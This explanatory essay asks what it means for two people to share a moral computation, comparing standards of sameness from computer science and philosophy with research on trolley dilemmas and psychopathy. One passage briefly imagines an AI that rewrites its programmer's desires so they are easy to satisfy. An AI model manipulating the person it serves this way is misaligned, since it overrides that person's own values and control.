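# When do two minds compute the same morality? Same verdicts, same dispositions or same procedure

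## What does it mean to say that two people share one moral computation?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. One metaethical view holds that a word such as "right" names a computation that takes in a description of a situation and returns a verdict. On this view, human brains carry out the computation whenever people think about what they ought to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out a version of this view in a series of essays in 2008.

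A moral computation is whatever process or function takes a described situation and yields a moral verdict, considered apart from the brain or machine that carries it out. If the view is correct, two people who argue about abortion are arguing about the same thing only if they share a moral computation, or nearly share one. But "the same computation" has several meanings. Two pocket calculators can give the same answers with different circuits inside, and two chess programs can choose the same move today but different moves tomorrow. Computer scientists have developed several standards for when two computations are the same, and these standards conflict.

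### Functions, algorithms and programs

A computation takes an input and produces an output. Multiplication, for example, takes two numbers, such as 19 and 103, and produces one number, 1957. In mathematics, a function pairs each input with exactly one output, without specifying how to get from one to the other. A program, at the other extreme, is a text in a particular language that specifies the steps in enough detail for a machine to execute them.

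An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, more specific than the function it computes but more abstract than any program that carries it out. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, uses sorting to separate these levels. The sorting function pairs every jumbled list with the same list in order, and at least two algorithms compute it. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, moves the smaller items in front of it and the larger ones behind, and then repeats this on each part. If a professor explains mergesort and the students each program it on their own, they will write many different programs that all implement mergesort.

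Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many programs can express the same algorithm. It is less clear when two programs express the same algorithm. Yanofsky calls this a partly subjective decision, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise rule captures it.

In moral judgment, the input is a described situation and the output is a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong". Two people might compute the same function with different algorithms. They might also use the same algorithm while their neurons carry it out in different ways.

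### "Right" as the name of a fixed question

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that replacing the word "right" with its meaning would take an enormous sentence. The sentence would cover whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been served, and much more, including the moral arguments that would sway the speaker on hearing them. Nobody can write this sentence down, because people use the computation it describes every hour of the day but have no more access to its details than to a list of their own neurons.

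A property of this kind can be real without being a physical part of anything. *The Meaning of Right* describes a mind that automatically sees every group of objects as having a certain "remainder-ness", which is in fact the remainder when their number is divided by five. To this mind, seventeen objects have the same remainder-ness as two. The seventeen objects carry no physical label, yet it is true that their remainder is 2 and not 3. On Yudkowsky's account, rightness works the same way but involves a far larger computation.

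To specify whose computation morality is, Yudkowsky distinguishes functions of one input from functions of two. "Sexy" can be a two-place function, which takes an admirer and an object of admiration, so that the answer varies with the admirer. It can also be a one-place function, if we fix a particular admirer's taste in advance and let only the object vary. Yudkowsky treats "right" as a one-place function. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill, but killing would not have become right, because "right", as he uses the word now, refers to a function that the pill does not change.

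The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky (2008) rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, using two imaginary calculators to explain why. When someone presses 2, plus and 3, an ordinary calculator works out 2 + 3, so only 5 is correct. The other calculator works out what it will itself display after those keys are pressed, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky held that human moral thought resembles the ordinary calculator. People do not experience themselves as asking "What will I decide to do?", a question that any decision would answer correctly.

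The distinction came out of a problem about artificial intelligence. A machine built to give its programmer whatever the programmer strongly wants could rewrite the programmer to want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, and then provide a great deal of it. Hardly anyone would call that a good outcome, which is some evidence that "good" does not mean "whatever I end up wanting". Yudkowsky adds that, in morality, people embody "a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework", but can only guess at its wording. He compares them to an ordinary calculator, whose question is present in its transistors but which cannot inspect them or print the question out.

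### Bob, Sally and the need for a test

Two people cannot directly compare the moral questions they are asking, because neither can write their question out in full. This matters when they disagree. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it is not. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who supplied this example, objected that on Yudkowsky's account each of them would merely be reporting a different set of norms. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that a real disagreement requires something that both parties are talking about and that it is possible to be wrong about.

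He has an answer for the possibility of error. Bob's morality is a compact specification that has to be unfolded, and its owner may unfold it badly. Yudkowsky compares it to a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, with six internal states and two symbols. A person can describe the machine aloud in seconds, but it writes a string of 1s whose length is a number of 1,440 digits before it halts. Knowing the description is a long way from knowing the result. Bob could therefore be mistaken about his own morality in several ways:

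- He might have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of.
- He might have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness.
- He might have rejected his religious upbringing as a guide and still let it tilt the scales without noticing.
- He might believe that scripture settles moral truth, and so adopt rules that he would drop if he lost that belief.

The difficult condition is that the two people share a subject. Yudkowsky concedes that Bob and Sally could be wrong about meeting it. Neither can inspect the computation behind the word "wrong", and if their computations differ enough, they only falsely believe that they disagree. He thinks this is rare among humans, and *The Meaning of Right* gives the psychological unity of humankind as the main reason for hope. His standard example of a mind that does not share the subject is an imaginary machine that cares only about the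 number of paperclips in the universe.

Yudkowsky (2012) makes the choice explicit in a later restatement, *By Which It May Be Judged*. He imagines three people who find a pie at the same moment. One wants all of it, one thinks a third each is fair, and one thinks fairness must take everybody's idea of fairness into account. For Yudkowsky, "fair" in so simple a case refers to a procedure of equal division, even if the person who wants the whole pie would like the word to mean something else. In harder cases, he writes, a dispute about fairness might come from an error in applying a shared function, a factual mistake about its inputs, or people attaching different functions to the same word.

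Mistakes of fact, slips and differences of meaning can all look alike to an onlooker, since each involves two people giving two verdicts. Mistakes of fact are the easiest to identify, because one can correct the facts and ask again. It is harder to tell a slip from a difference of meaning. Suppose Bob and Sally agree on every relevant fact and still give opposite answers. They do not compute the same function if we judge by those answers alone. We can say that they share a computation and that one of them has slipped only if our standard of sameness depends on more than the answers they gave.

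Such a slip is called a performance error, meaning a verdict that departs from the computation the judge is taken to be carrying out. Yudkowsky's example is a calculator that displays 1959 for 19 times 103 because a cosmic ray hit a transistor. The calculator still obeys the laws of physics. Its answer is wrong only relative to the model its user had in mind, and one could equally well say that it carried out some other computation correctly. The user's purpose determines the model for a calculator, but it is less obvious what does so for a brain, and Chappell doubted that the physical facts are enough.

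### What the essays leave open

Yudkowsky's account therefore needs a test of sameness, and his own text does not choose one. It contains at least three.

The multiplication example suggests that two people share a computation if they compute the same function. A person can learn that a rectangle of 19 by 103 pebbles contains 1957 pebbles by counting them or by multiplying. A hundred calculators may do the sum "in a hundred different ways", Yudkowsky writes, and one should still expect the same answer from all of them. One calculator might add up nineteen 103s, another might add 57 to 1900, and a third might add up twenty 103s to get 2060 and then subtract 103. If these all count as the same computation, then only the pairing of inputs with outputs matters.

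But Yudkowsky also insists that we expect the calculators to agree before anyone looks at their screens, because we know how they are built, or have at least been told that two of them have the same circuit diagram. Here, sharing a computation depends on structure. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* also leans toward structure. It states that two minds that only seem to disagree would "simply be directed by different algorithms", and that Bob's morality is a folded specification and "not a flat list of outputs".

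The two passages can be reconciled if two people share a morality when their answers match, and matching circuits are good evidence that the answers will match. This is probably the most natural reading. It fits the 2012 essay's talk of logical functions. It also fits a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the essays. That page, *normative extrapolated volition*, treats "What is right?" as a question about the result of running "a certain logical function over possible states of the world". But the text doesn't require this reading. Yudkowsky rejects a flat list of what Bob now asserts, which is much shorter than the list of everything Bob's specification would unfold into. Rejecting the short list leaves open whether two specifications with the same complete list would be one morality or two.

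A person's values can also change. In the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Ord pressed Yudkowsky to say what a given person's question is, using the example of Mary, who now values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Is her question about her own pleasure or everyone's? Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. He described a person's question as "an initial state that includes the specification of how it changes".

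If a second woman valued only her own pleasure, exactly as Mary does today, but, unlike Mary, would never be moved by any argument, the two would give the same verdicts today. On Yudkowsky's account, they would still embody different questions. The multiplication example hides this difference because arguments can't change how a calculator multiplies. Yudkowsky also allowed that a person who heard the same arguments in a different order might settle on different moral views. If so, the history of a moral view would matter as well as its starting point.

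Yudkowsky does not always require exact sameness. In the sophisticated dialogue he writes for Bob and Sally, Bob is content to go on arguing if their meanings are similar "up to the third decimal place", provided the two ought to give similar answers on the issue at hand. This presupposes a way to measure the distance between two moral computations, which Yudkowsky does not supply. His essays aimed instead to show how moral claims could be true or false in a physical world, and according to LessWrong's *Metaethics*, he worried that they had failed to get even their central point across.

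### Two vocabularies and a list of candidates

Anyone searching the literature for a test of whether two people share a moral computation will find that philosophers and computer scientists draw the line between "extensional" and "intensional" in different places.

In computer science and mathematical logic, the extension of a function is its set of input-output pairs, and its intension is the rule that produces the output from the input. "Add one" and "add two, then subtract one" have the same extension but different intensions. Taylor (1999), in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, traces the extensional view to a definition Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proposed in 1829, under which two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

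Philosophers of language distinguish extension from intension using possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of "the highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas", which have the same extension because both refer to Everest. Their intensions differ because there is a possible world where Mount Rushmore is some 30,000 feet taller and the highest mountain on earth is in South Dakota. By this standard, "add one" and "add two, then subtract one" have the same extension and intension, since arithmetic is the same in every possible world. Philosophers call any distinction finer than intension "hyperintensional". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure, which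 are necessarily the same prospect, though people are more likely to believe in a good outcome when they hear about the 40%.

The two vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| What two judges have in common | Computer scientist's term | Philosopher's term |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdicts on the cases that have actually come up | agreement on the cases tested | sameness of extension |
| The same verdicts on every possible case | extensional equivalence | sameness of intension |
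| The same way of arriving at the verdicts | intensional sameness | hyperintensional sameness |

With the computer scientist's terms, which are the more convenient ones for comparing procedures, the candidate tests are these:

- Agreement on actual cases: two judges have given the same verdicts on the cases they have met or that somebody has tested them on.
- Extensional equivalence: they would give the same verdict on every possible case, by whatever means.
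- Trace equivalence, which suits judges who respond move by move, as people do in an argument: they have the same set of possible sequences of visible actions.
- Bisimilarity, a stricter relative of trace equivalence: each can match the other's every move, and remains able to do so after each move.
- Sameness of algorithm: they follow the same step-by-step procedure.
- Strong equivalence, a term of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn: they compute the same function by the same algorithm on the same basic operations. Weak equivalence is his term for sameness of function alone.

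### Four judges

The differences between these tests are easier to see in four imaginary judges with a very simple morality than in the complexity of real moral judgement. Every case they judge has three features: the number of people an act would save (1 to 5), the number it would harm (1 to 5), and whether the harm is the means of saving people or only a side effect. That makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 possible cases.

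Ada permits an act if it saves more people than it harms and the harm is not a means of saving them. She counts first, and if the act fails that test, she forbids it without checking whether the harm is a means. Ben applies the same two tests in reverse order, so if the harm is a means, he forbids the act without counting. Cal applies only the counting test. Dot applies neither test and looks up Ada's verdict in a table of 50 cases.

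| Case | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 saved, 1 harmed, side effect | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| 5 saved, 1 harmed, means | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
| 1 saved, 3 harmed, side effect | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| 1 saved, 3 harmed, means | forbids, on numbers | forbids, on means | forbids | forbids |

In 10 of the 25 combinations of saved and harmed, more people are saved than harmed. Ada permits those 10 only when the harm is a side effect, and so permits 10 of the 50 cases and forbids 40. Cal permits 20, because he also permits those 10 when the harm is a means. He and Ada agree on the remaining 40 cases, and an examiner who asked only about side effects would never find a difference between them.

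Ada and Ben reach the same verdicts on all 50 cases, but in the 15 that fail both tests, they forbid the act on different grounds. Whether they follow the same algorithm is debatable. Yanofsky counts two programs as the same algorithm when they run two unrelated processes in opposite orders, which supports counting Ada's and Ben's procedures as the same. But in his example both processes always run, whereas Ada and Ben stop as soon as a case fails a test.

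Dot also matches Ada everywhere. She resembles the calculators in Yudkowsky's earlier parable *Artificial Addition* (2007), in which people can add but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators from giant tables of sums, which experts enter by hand for numbers up to one hundred, so asking for two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. Similarly, Dot's table has no row for an act that would save six people and harm one as a side effect, while Ada can reach a verdict at once using her two tests.

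## Is it enough that two people agree on every case they have actually met?

Agreement on actual cases is the least demanding of the candidate tests, and much can be said for it. Bob and Sally can each hear what the other calls wrong, so they can check whether they agree. Agreeing on verdicts is also most of what people who live together need from one another. A hospital committee that decides which patients receive a scarce drug can do its work if its members keep reaching the same decisions, however they reach them. Sally takes roughly this attitude in Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, where she is inclined to treat her question and Bob's as the same "until proven otherwise".

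Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) strengthens the case with a story about Martians who behave just as humans do. The two peoples learn each other's languages, trade and write for each other's journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work by very different mechanisms from human ones. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. Something similar seems true of morality. If the Martians had spent a century condemning the same frauds and cruelties as humans, learning that their minds work differently would be a poor reason to conclude that they had never been talking about right and wrong.

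But Block's Martians would also act as humans would in situations that have never come up, while two people who have agreed on every case so far may disagree on a new one.

### What the cases met leave open

Suppose Ada and Cal serve on the drug committee. Giving the drug to some patients leaves others worse off, but the harm helps nobody, so it is always a side effect. Over the years they meet all 25 combinations of numbers saved and harmed, and they agree every time. Then a doctor proposes infecting one unwilling patient to make a serum from his blood that will save five. Ada forbids it and Cal permits it. They would disagree on 10 of the 25 cases in which the harm is a means, and their earlier verdicts gave no evidence of this.

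That record fits far more than two moralities. A verdict function for this small world assigns "permit" or "forbid" to each of the 50 cases. The committee's decisions settle 25 of those assignments and leave the other 25 free to go either way, so 2 to the power 25, or 33,554,432, verdict functions fit everything the committee has decided. Each new case halves the number. Even after 24 more cases, two functions would remain. (Saul Kripke built a more radical puzzle, about what it is to follow a rule at all, on the same shortage of cases.)

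A preference for simple rules would not lead an observer to Ada's rule, even if it excluded most of these functions as contrived, such as the one that matches Ada everywhere except where an act would save exactly four people by harming two. Cal's rule is simpler than Ada's because it has one test and hers has two. Someone who had watched Ada for years and then guessed the simplest rule that fitted her decisions would conclude that she had Cal's morality.

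How much a record of agreement shows depends on how the cases arose. A case drawn at random from the 50 has a one in five chance of separating Ada and Cal. They would agree on all of ten random draws about 11% of the time, and on all of twenty about 1% of the time. Long agreement on random cases would therefore be strong evidence that they share a verdict function, or have verdict functions that differ on few cases. But people don't meet moral cases at random. A committee that allocates drugs meets cases about allocating drugs, and law and custom prevent other cases from arising. Few people ever have to decide whether to kill one person to save five.

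Real situations also have many more than three features. Thirty features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations. A person who judged a new combination every minute for eighty years, without sleeping, would judge about 42 million.

In another respect the test is too strict. Suppose Ben misreads a 2 as a 5 and permits an act he would normally forbid. By this test he and Ada no longer share a moral computation, because the test compares only the verdicts given and makes no allowance for performance errors.

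### Block's lookup table

Block's main argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is against the view that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This standard is more demanding than agreement on actual cases, because a machine's possible replies matter as much as its actual ones. The view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

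To refute it, he imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. They might decide what is sensible by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. It can answer anything that anyone could type in the hour, yet Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and whose brilliant play is therefore no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

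One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list needs about 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible to refute them.

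Like Block's machine, Dot repeats someone else's answers. She forbids an act only when Ada has already forbidden it, so the moral sense people admire in her is Ada's. The problem of size also disappears if the test covers only actual cases. The machine needs an enormous list because it must be ready for every possible conversation, but matching the drug committee's record takes a list of just 25 decisions. Agreement on actual cases is therefore much easier to fake than the capacity Block attacked.

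Block's conclusion, however, is about intelligence. His argument does not show that a lookup table computes a different function from the person it imitates. Someone who thinks a moral computation is just a function can accept Block's argument and still hold that Dot and Ada share a moral computation. The argument also does not distinguish Ada from Ben. Block rules out one kind of inner processing as unintelligent, but he does not require intelligent beings to be alike inside, so he can count the Martians as intelligent.

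### The same answer for different reasons

Ada and Cal are invented, but real people's matching verdicts may also hide differences of this kind. Most of the evidence on this comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless you push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call the answer "push" utilitarian, after the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally.

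Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 208 undergraduates 14 such dilemmas and three personality questionnaires. Preference for the utilitarian answers correlated with psychopathic traits, such as low empathy and callousness (0.38), with Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people (0.35), and with a sense that life is meaningless (0.21). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one; a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. The first two correlations remained when Bartels and Pizarro allowed for gender and for the wish to make a good impression.

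Their explanation is that some people reach the answer by reasoning about how to do the most good, while others reach it because they feel little aversion to causing a death. Bartels and Pizarro imagine a man who finds the thought of pushing someone off a footbridge appealing, whether or not it saves any lives. He gives the same answer as a utilitarian philosopher, but it would be silly to infer that he accepts the philosopher's theory. They also caution that their questionnaire could not establish that any student was clinically psychopathic, and that the character of people who favour an answer does not make it wrong. Paytas (2014) nevertheless thought the study threatened utilitarian verdicts, and defended them in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*. Whether those verdicts are correct is a separate question from whether the people who give them share a computation.

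Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested the point more directly. If people who would push the stranger really want to do the most good for everyone, they should also favour doing good when it costs them something. Four online studies of Americans looked for this pattern:

- In the first study (194 people), those who endorsed more sacrifices were more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive who pads his expenses by $3,000 a year (correlation 0.25).
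- In the second (283 people), they said they would give slightly less of an imagined $100 bonus to a charity for people in poor countries (−0.12). They were also slightly more likely to agree that an action is rational only if it serves one's own interest (0.16).
- In the third (190 people), judging the sacrifices less wrong had almost no relationship with utilitarian views on real questions, such as whether rich people ought to help the poor abroad (−0.03).
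- The fourth (232 people) used new stories that set the greater good against self, family or country, such as saving a peace negotiator or one's own mother. Again there was almost no relationship with verdicts on the sacrifices (−0.04).

The correlations in the first two studies are small. The near-zero results in the last two matter more here, because a sample of 232 would probably have revealed a correlation of 0.2. Someone who knows a person's answer to the footbridge case can therefore predict very little about that person's answer to the case of the negotiator and the mother. Some findings did not fit the expected pattern. In the third study, psychopathic traits had no relationship with sacrificial verdicts. In the fourth, people could give away part of a real bonus of up to one dollar, and the amount they gave had no relationship with their verdicts or with psychopathic traits. The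 amount given was a crude measure, however, because 41% gave nothing.

*Sidetracked by trolleys* explains how people with such different outlooks can reach the same verdicts. Utilitarians and egoists reject many of the same conventional moral rules, utilitarians because they want to maximise the good of all and egoists because they care only about themselves. We therefore cannot distinguish them with a dilemma that tests only whether someone will break the rule against killing.

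The main critics are Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They ran seven studies and replicated many of the findings of Kahane and colleagues, but interpret them differently. In their analysis, antisocial people are less reluctant to do harm but no more concerned than others with good outcomes. Ordinary people who endorse a sacrifice do so partly because they want to minimise harm. Philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists are especially likely to endorse it. On the question of shared computation, both sides accept that a verdict of "push" can come from a weak reluctance to harm, but they disagree about how often it also comes from concern for the people on the track. A post on moral dilemmas in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* cites the finding about philosophers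 but cautions that it does not show that laypeople give the same answer for the same reasons.

### Psychopaths who give normal answers

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested whether psychopaths give unusual verdicts, as they should if callousness makes people more willing to push. They put 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. All three groups were less willing to do harm with their own hands than at a distance, for instance by flipping a switch. The groups did not differ significantly in how many sacrifices they endorsed (F(2,69) = 0.21, p = 0.81). However, a standard stress test raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men.

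The title overstates what 14 men can establish. A simple comparison between groups of 14 and 35 is likely to detect a difference only if it is large, around 0.9 standard deviations. There were signs of a smaller difference, as the psychopathic offenders were 20 to 40 percentage points more permissive in four of the 11 close-contact dilemmas where the sacrifice would benefit other people. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that offenders may imitate an average person's answers because they fear the consequences for their treatment or imprisonment. Cima and colleagues had tried to rule out lying by asking directly, in a questionnaire, how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. The groups scored alike on that too, but a man who disguises his answers to the dilemmas could also disguise his answers to the questionnaire.

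Later research falls between the two results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. They list replications of the null result among French students and American volunteers, and a partial replication of Bartels and Pizarro's result among prisoners. The wording of the question may matter too. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) ran the French study, and their title says that psychopathic traits alter "moral choice but not moral judgment". Cima and colleagues had asked about choice ("Would you...?"). The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that psychopathic people very often answer as others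 do on simpler tasks, such as sorting theft and charity into wrong and right.

They may do so in something like Dot's way. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, who asked people to sort misdeeds into moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, and breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. They told them that exactly half belonged in each group. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict worse sorting, and intelligence explained 54% of the variance. The article suggests that an intelligent person can sort well by picking up patterns in how other people use words. Someone who sorts this way is consulting other people's verdicts, as Dot consults Ada's. The imitation had limits, since people who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did sort less accurately.

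### Would more cases expose the difference?

A defender of judging by verdicts has a good reply to most of this evidence, which is that asking about more cases would reveal the differences. Cal and Ada disagree about the proposal to infect an unwilling patient. The man who likes pushing people and the philosopher who wants to save lives disagree about pushing someone off a footbridge when nobody is on the track below. An egoist and a utilitarian disagree when the greater good requires a sacrifice from the person answering. Kahane and colleagues relied largely on this method. They asked the same people for further verdicts, about charity, family and foreigners, and found that sacrificial verdicts can hide different concerns.

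The critics' methods also work by adding cases. *Is it fair to kill one to save five* (Conway et al., 2024) describes a technique that gives each person two versions of every dilemma, with different outcomes, and notes that the resulting scores describe patterns of response, not psychological mechanisms. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* covers a related technique that estimates separately how much people respond to consequences and to moral norms. People high in psychopathy respond less to norms in sample after sample, and in several samples they also respond less to consequences. A person can therefore give the "utilitarian" answer more often than average while caring less than average about consequences, and only a varied set of cases reveals this. These studies are good evidence that agreeing on the cases two people happen to have met is not enough, but much weaker evidence that sharing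 a morality requires a shared inner procedure, since a longer list of verdicts can reveal most of the differences they found.

The difference that Cima and colleagues propose may be an exception. If psychopaths know what is right but don't care, no further verdict will distinguish them from other people, because they differ in what they do. Kahane and colleagues found a hint of this in their second study, where people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to predict that they would carry out the sacrifice, even after the researchers allowed for how right or wrong they judged it to be (0.21). If a moral computation is whatever produces verdicts, a psychopath of this kind shares it but fails to act on it. Yudkowsky writes that a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with other people if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others.

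Asking about more cases also has a practical limit. Kahane and colleagues knew which cases to add because they already suspected that some people who would push the stranger were egoists. An examiner without that suspicion may not know what to add. Also, people will never face most of the cases that separate them in these studies, so an examiner who uses those cases is already asking what two people would say. By that standard, Ada and Cal had different moralities throughout the years they agreed.

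## Would agreement on every possible case settle the matter?

Ada and Cal agreed throughout their years on the drug committee but would have disagreed about the serum. To rule out hidden disagreements like this, a test has to cover every case that could arise, including those that never will. If f(x) is one judge's verdict on case x and g(x) is another's, the judges are extensionally equivalent when f(x) = g(x) for every x.

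Ada, Ben and Dot pass this test on the 50 cases, and Cal fails it. But the result depends on the range of cases. Under a definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithms, equivalence of*, two equivalent procedures must, for every input, either give the same answer or both give none. By that definition, Dot is no longer equivalent to Ada once the cases include acts that save six people, because her table has no row for them.

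### The case for stopping here

If Ada and Ben agree on every possible case, no patient, new law or thought experiment can lead them to different verdicts. A hospital that replaced one with the other would decide every case the same way. The test also separates the egoist from the utilitarian, even if the cases they disagree on rarely arise.

Another argument appeals to truth. A product is the same whichever of Yudkowsky's hundred calculators works it out. If moral truth is likewise the value of a function, a verdict is correct when it matches that value, however it was reached. Ada and Ben would then be right and wrong about exactly the same cases. Even if they meant different things by "wrong", the difference could never make "it is wrong to infect this patient" true when Ada says it and false when Ben does.

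A drawback of this view is that it treats some very different procedures as the same. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) gives the example of two short programs. The first searches thousands of values of n and x for whole-number solutions to 2ⁿ − 7 = x² and returns the largest x it finds, 181. The second returns 181 without calculating anything. They give the same output for every input, so they are extensionally equivalent, which Sohail and Ali call the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms. Dot is related to Ada much as the second program is related to the first.

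### Why no general method can check it

In a small world with only 50 possible cases, an examiner can easily check whether the two judges agree by putting every case to both and comparing their answers. Sohail and Ali point out that this works for any finite set of inputs, as long as both programs always finish. If there are infinitely many inputs, the comparison never ends, and Rice's theorem shows that no other general method can replace it.

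The theorem concerns properties of programs that depend only on the function the program computes. "Permits at least one act" is such a property, because two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Is under ten lines long" is not, because a short program and a long one can compute the same function. According to the theorem, if some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

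The Encyclopedia of Mathematics derives this from a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Take any computable method of turning programs into other programs. Kleene proved that at least one program S computes the same function as the program that the method turns it into. The proof of Rice's theorem then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program could always detect the property. Choose a program A that has the property and a program B that lacks it.
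2. Use the detector to build a method that replaces every program that has the property with B, and every program that lacks it with A.
3. By Kleene's theorem, some program S computes the same function as its replacement.
4. If S has the property, its replacement is B, which lacks it. If S lacks the property, its replacement is A, which has it.
5. Either way, two programs that compute the same function differ in a property that depends only on the function. That is impossible, so the detector cannot exist.

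"Computes the same function as Ada's program" is a property of this kind. A general method for telling whether two programs compute the same function would detect it, so no such method exists.

For example, imagine a world with infinitely many numbered cases and a judge who copies Ada's verdicts with one exception. Before judging case n, this judge runs an unrelated program for n steps, and if the program has stopped by then, she reverses Ada's verdict. She matches Ada on every case only if the program never stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such judges matched Ada could also always tell whether a program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

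Despite Rice's theorem, we can still settle whether some particular pairs are equivalent. Ada and Ben would be equivalent even with no limit on the numbers saved and harmed, because a case that passes both tests in one order also passes them in the other. There are also methods that work for restricted classes of program. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes one such class, Yanov schemes, which are bare outlines of programs. Two schemes count as equivalent if they can run through the same sequences of operations, and there is a method for deciding whether they can. This standard compares steps and not just results, so comparing how two procedures work is sometimes easier than comparing all their verdicts.

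Bob and Sally are finite creatures. Each can take in descriptions only up to some length, and there are finitely many of those, so the theorem does not rule out comparing them on every case in principle. In practice, there can be too many cases to check. If cases have thirty yes-or-no features, a computer that checked a million cases a second would finish in about 18 minutes. With three hundred features, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, and the computer would need far longer than the age of the universe. An examiner who questions Bob and Sally can therefore discover that they differ by finding one case that divides them, but cannot in practice confirm that they agree on every case, even if they do.

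### One property or two?

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether two properties that always go together are really one. If they are, Bob and Sally are talking about the same property whenever Bob's "right" and Sally's "right" apply to the same acts in every possible world. The philosopher Frank Jackson used this principle to argue that rightness is a property we could in theory describe without moral words.

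The argument starts from the premise that moral facts supervene on other facts, meaning that two possible worlds with the same complete non-moral description must also be morally alike. Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, take a moral sentence and consider all the worlds where it is true. Each of these worlds has a complete non-moral description, and joining the descriptions with "or" produces one enormous non-moral sentence. This sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as the moral one. If it were true in any other world, that world would match one of the originals in every non-moral respect but differ from it morally, which supervenience rules out.

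Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets out the version of the argument for rightness from Jackson's 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*:

1. Every possible right act has a complete description in non-moral terms, including its relations to everything else in its world.
2. Join these descriptions with "or". Every right act fits the result.
3. No other act fits it, because an act that did would be just like some right act in every non-moral respect, and so would be right as well.
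4. Properties that go together in every possible world are one property.
5. Therefore rightness is the property of fitting the long description.

In the judges' small world, we can write the description out in full. Ada permits ten cases, so an act is permissible by her standard if it saves two and harms one as a side effect, or saves three and harms one as a side effect, and so on through all ten. Dot's table marks the same ten cases "permit". If step 4 is correct, Ada and Dot find the same property, Ada by counting and Dot by looking it up.

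Williamson (2001) criticizes step 3 in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, arguing that the conclusion requires a stronger claim than the one Jackson cites about whole worlds, and that the stronger versions are more doubtful. But the main dispute is about step 4. Jackson and Pettit say that the equivalence of the two sentences does not prove that moral properties are descriptive, though they think it makes a very strong case.

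The standard counterexample comes from geometry. Any closed figure with straight sides that is triangular (has three angles) must also be trilateral (has three sides), and vice versa. Many philosophers still think these are different properties, and they call a distinction between properties that necessarily go together hyperintensional. Jackson and Pettit discuss a similar pair, equilateral and equiangular triangles, and reply that the arguments for a difference concern our concepts, not properties in the sense of ways things might be.

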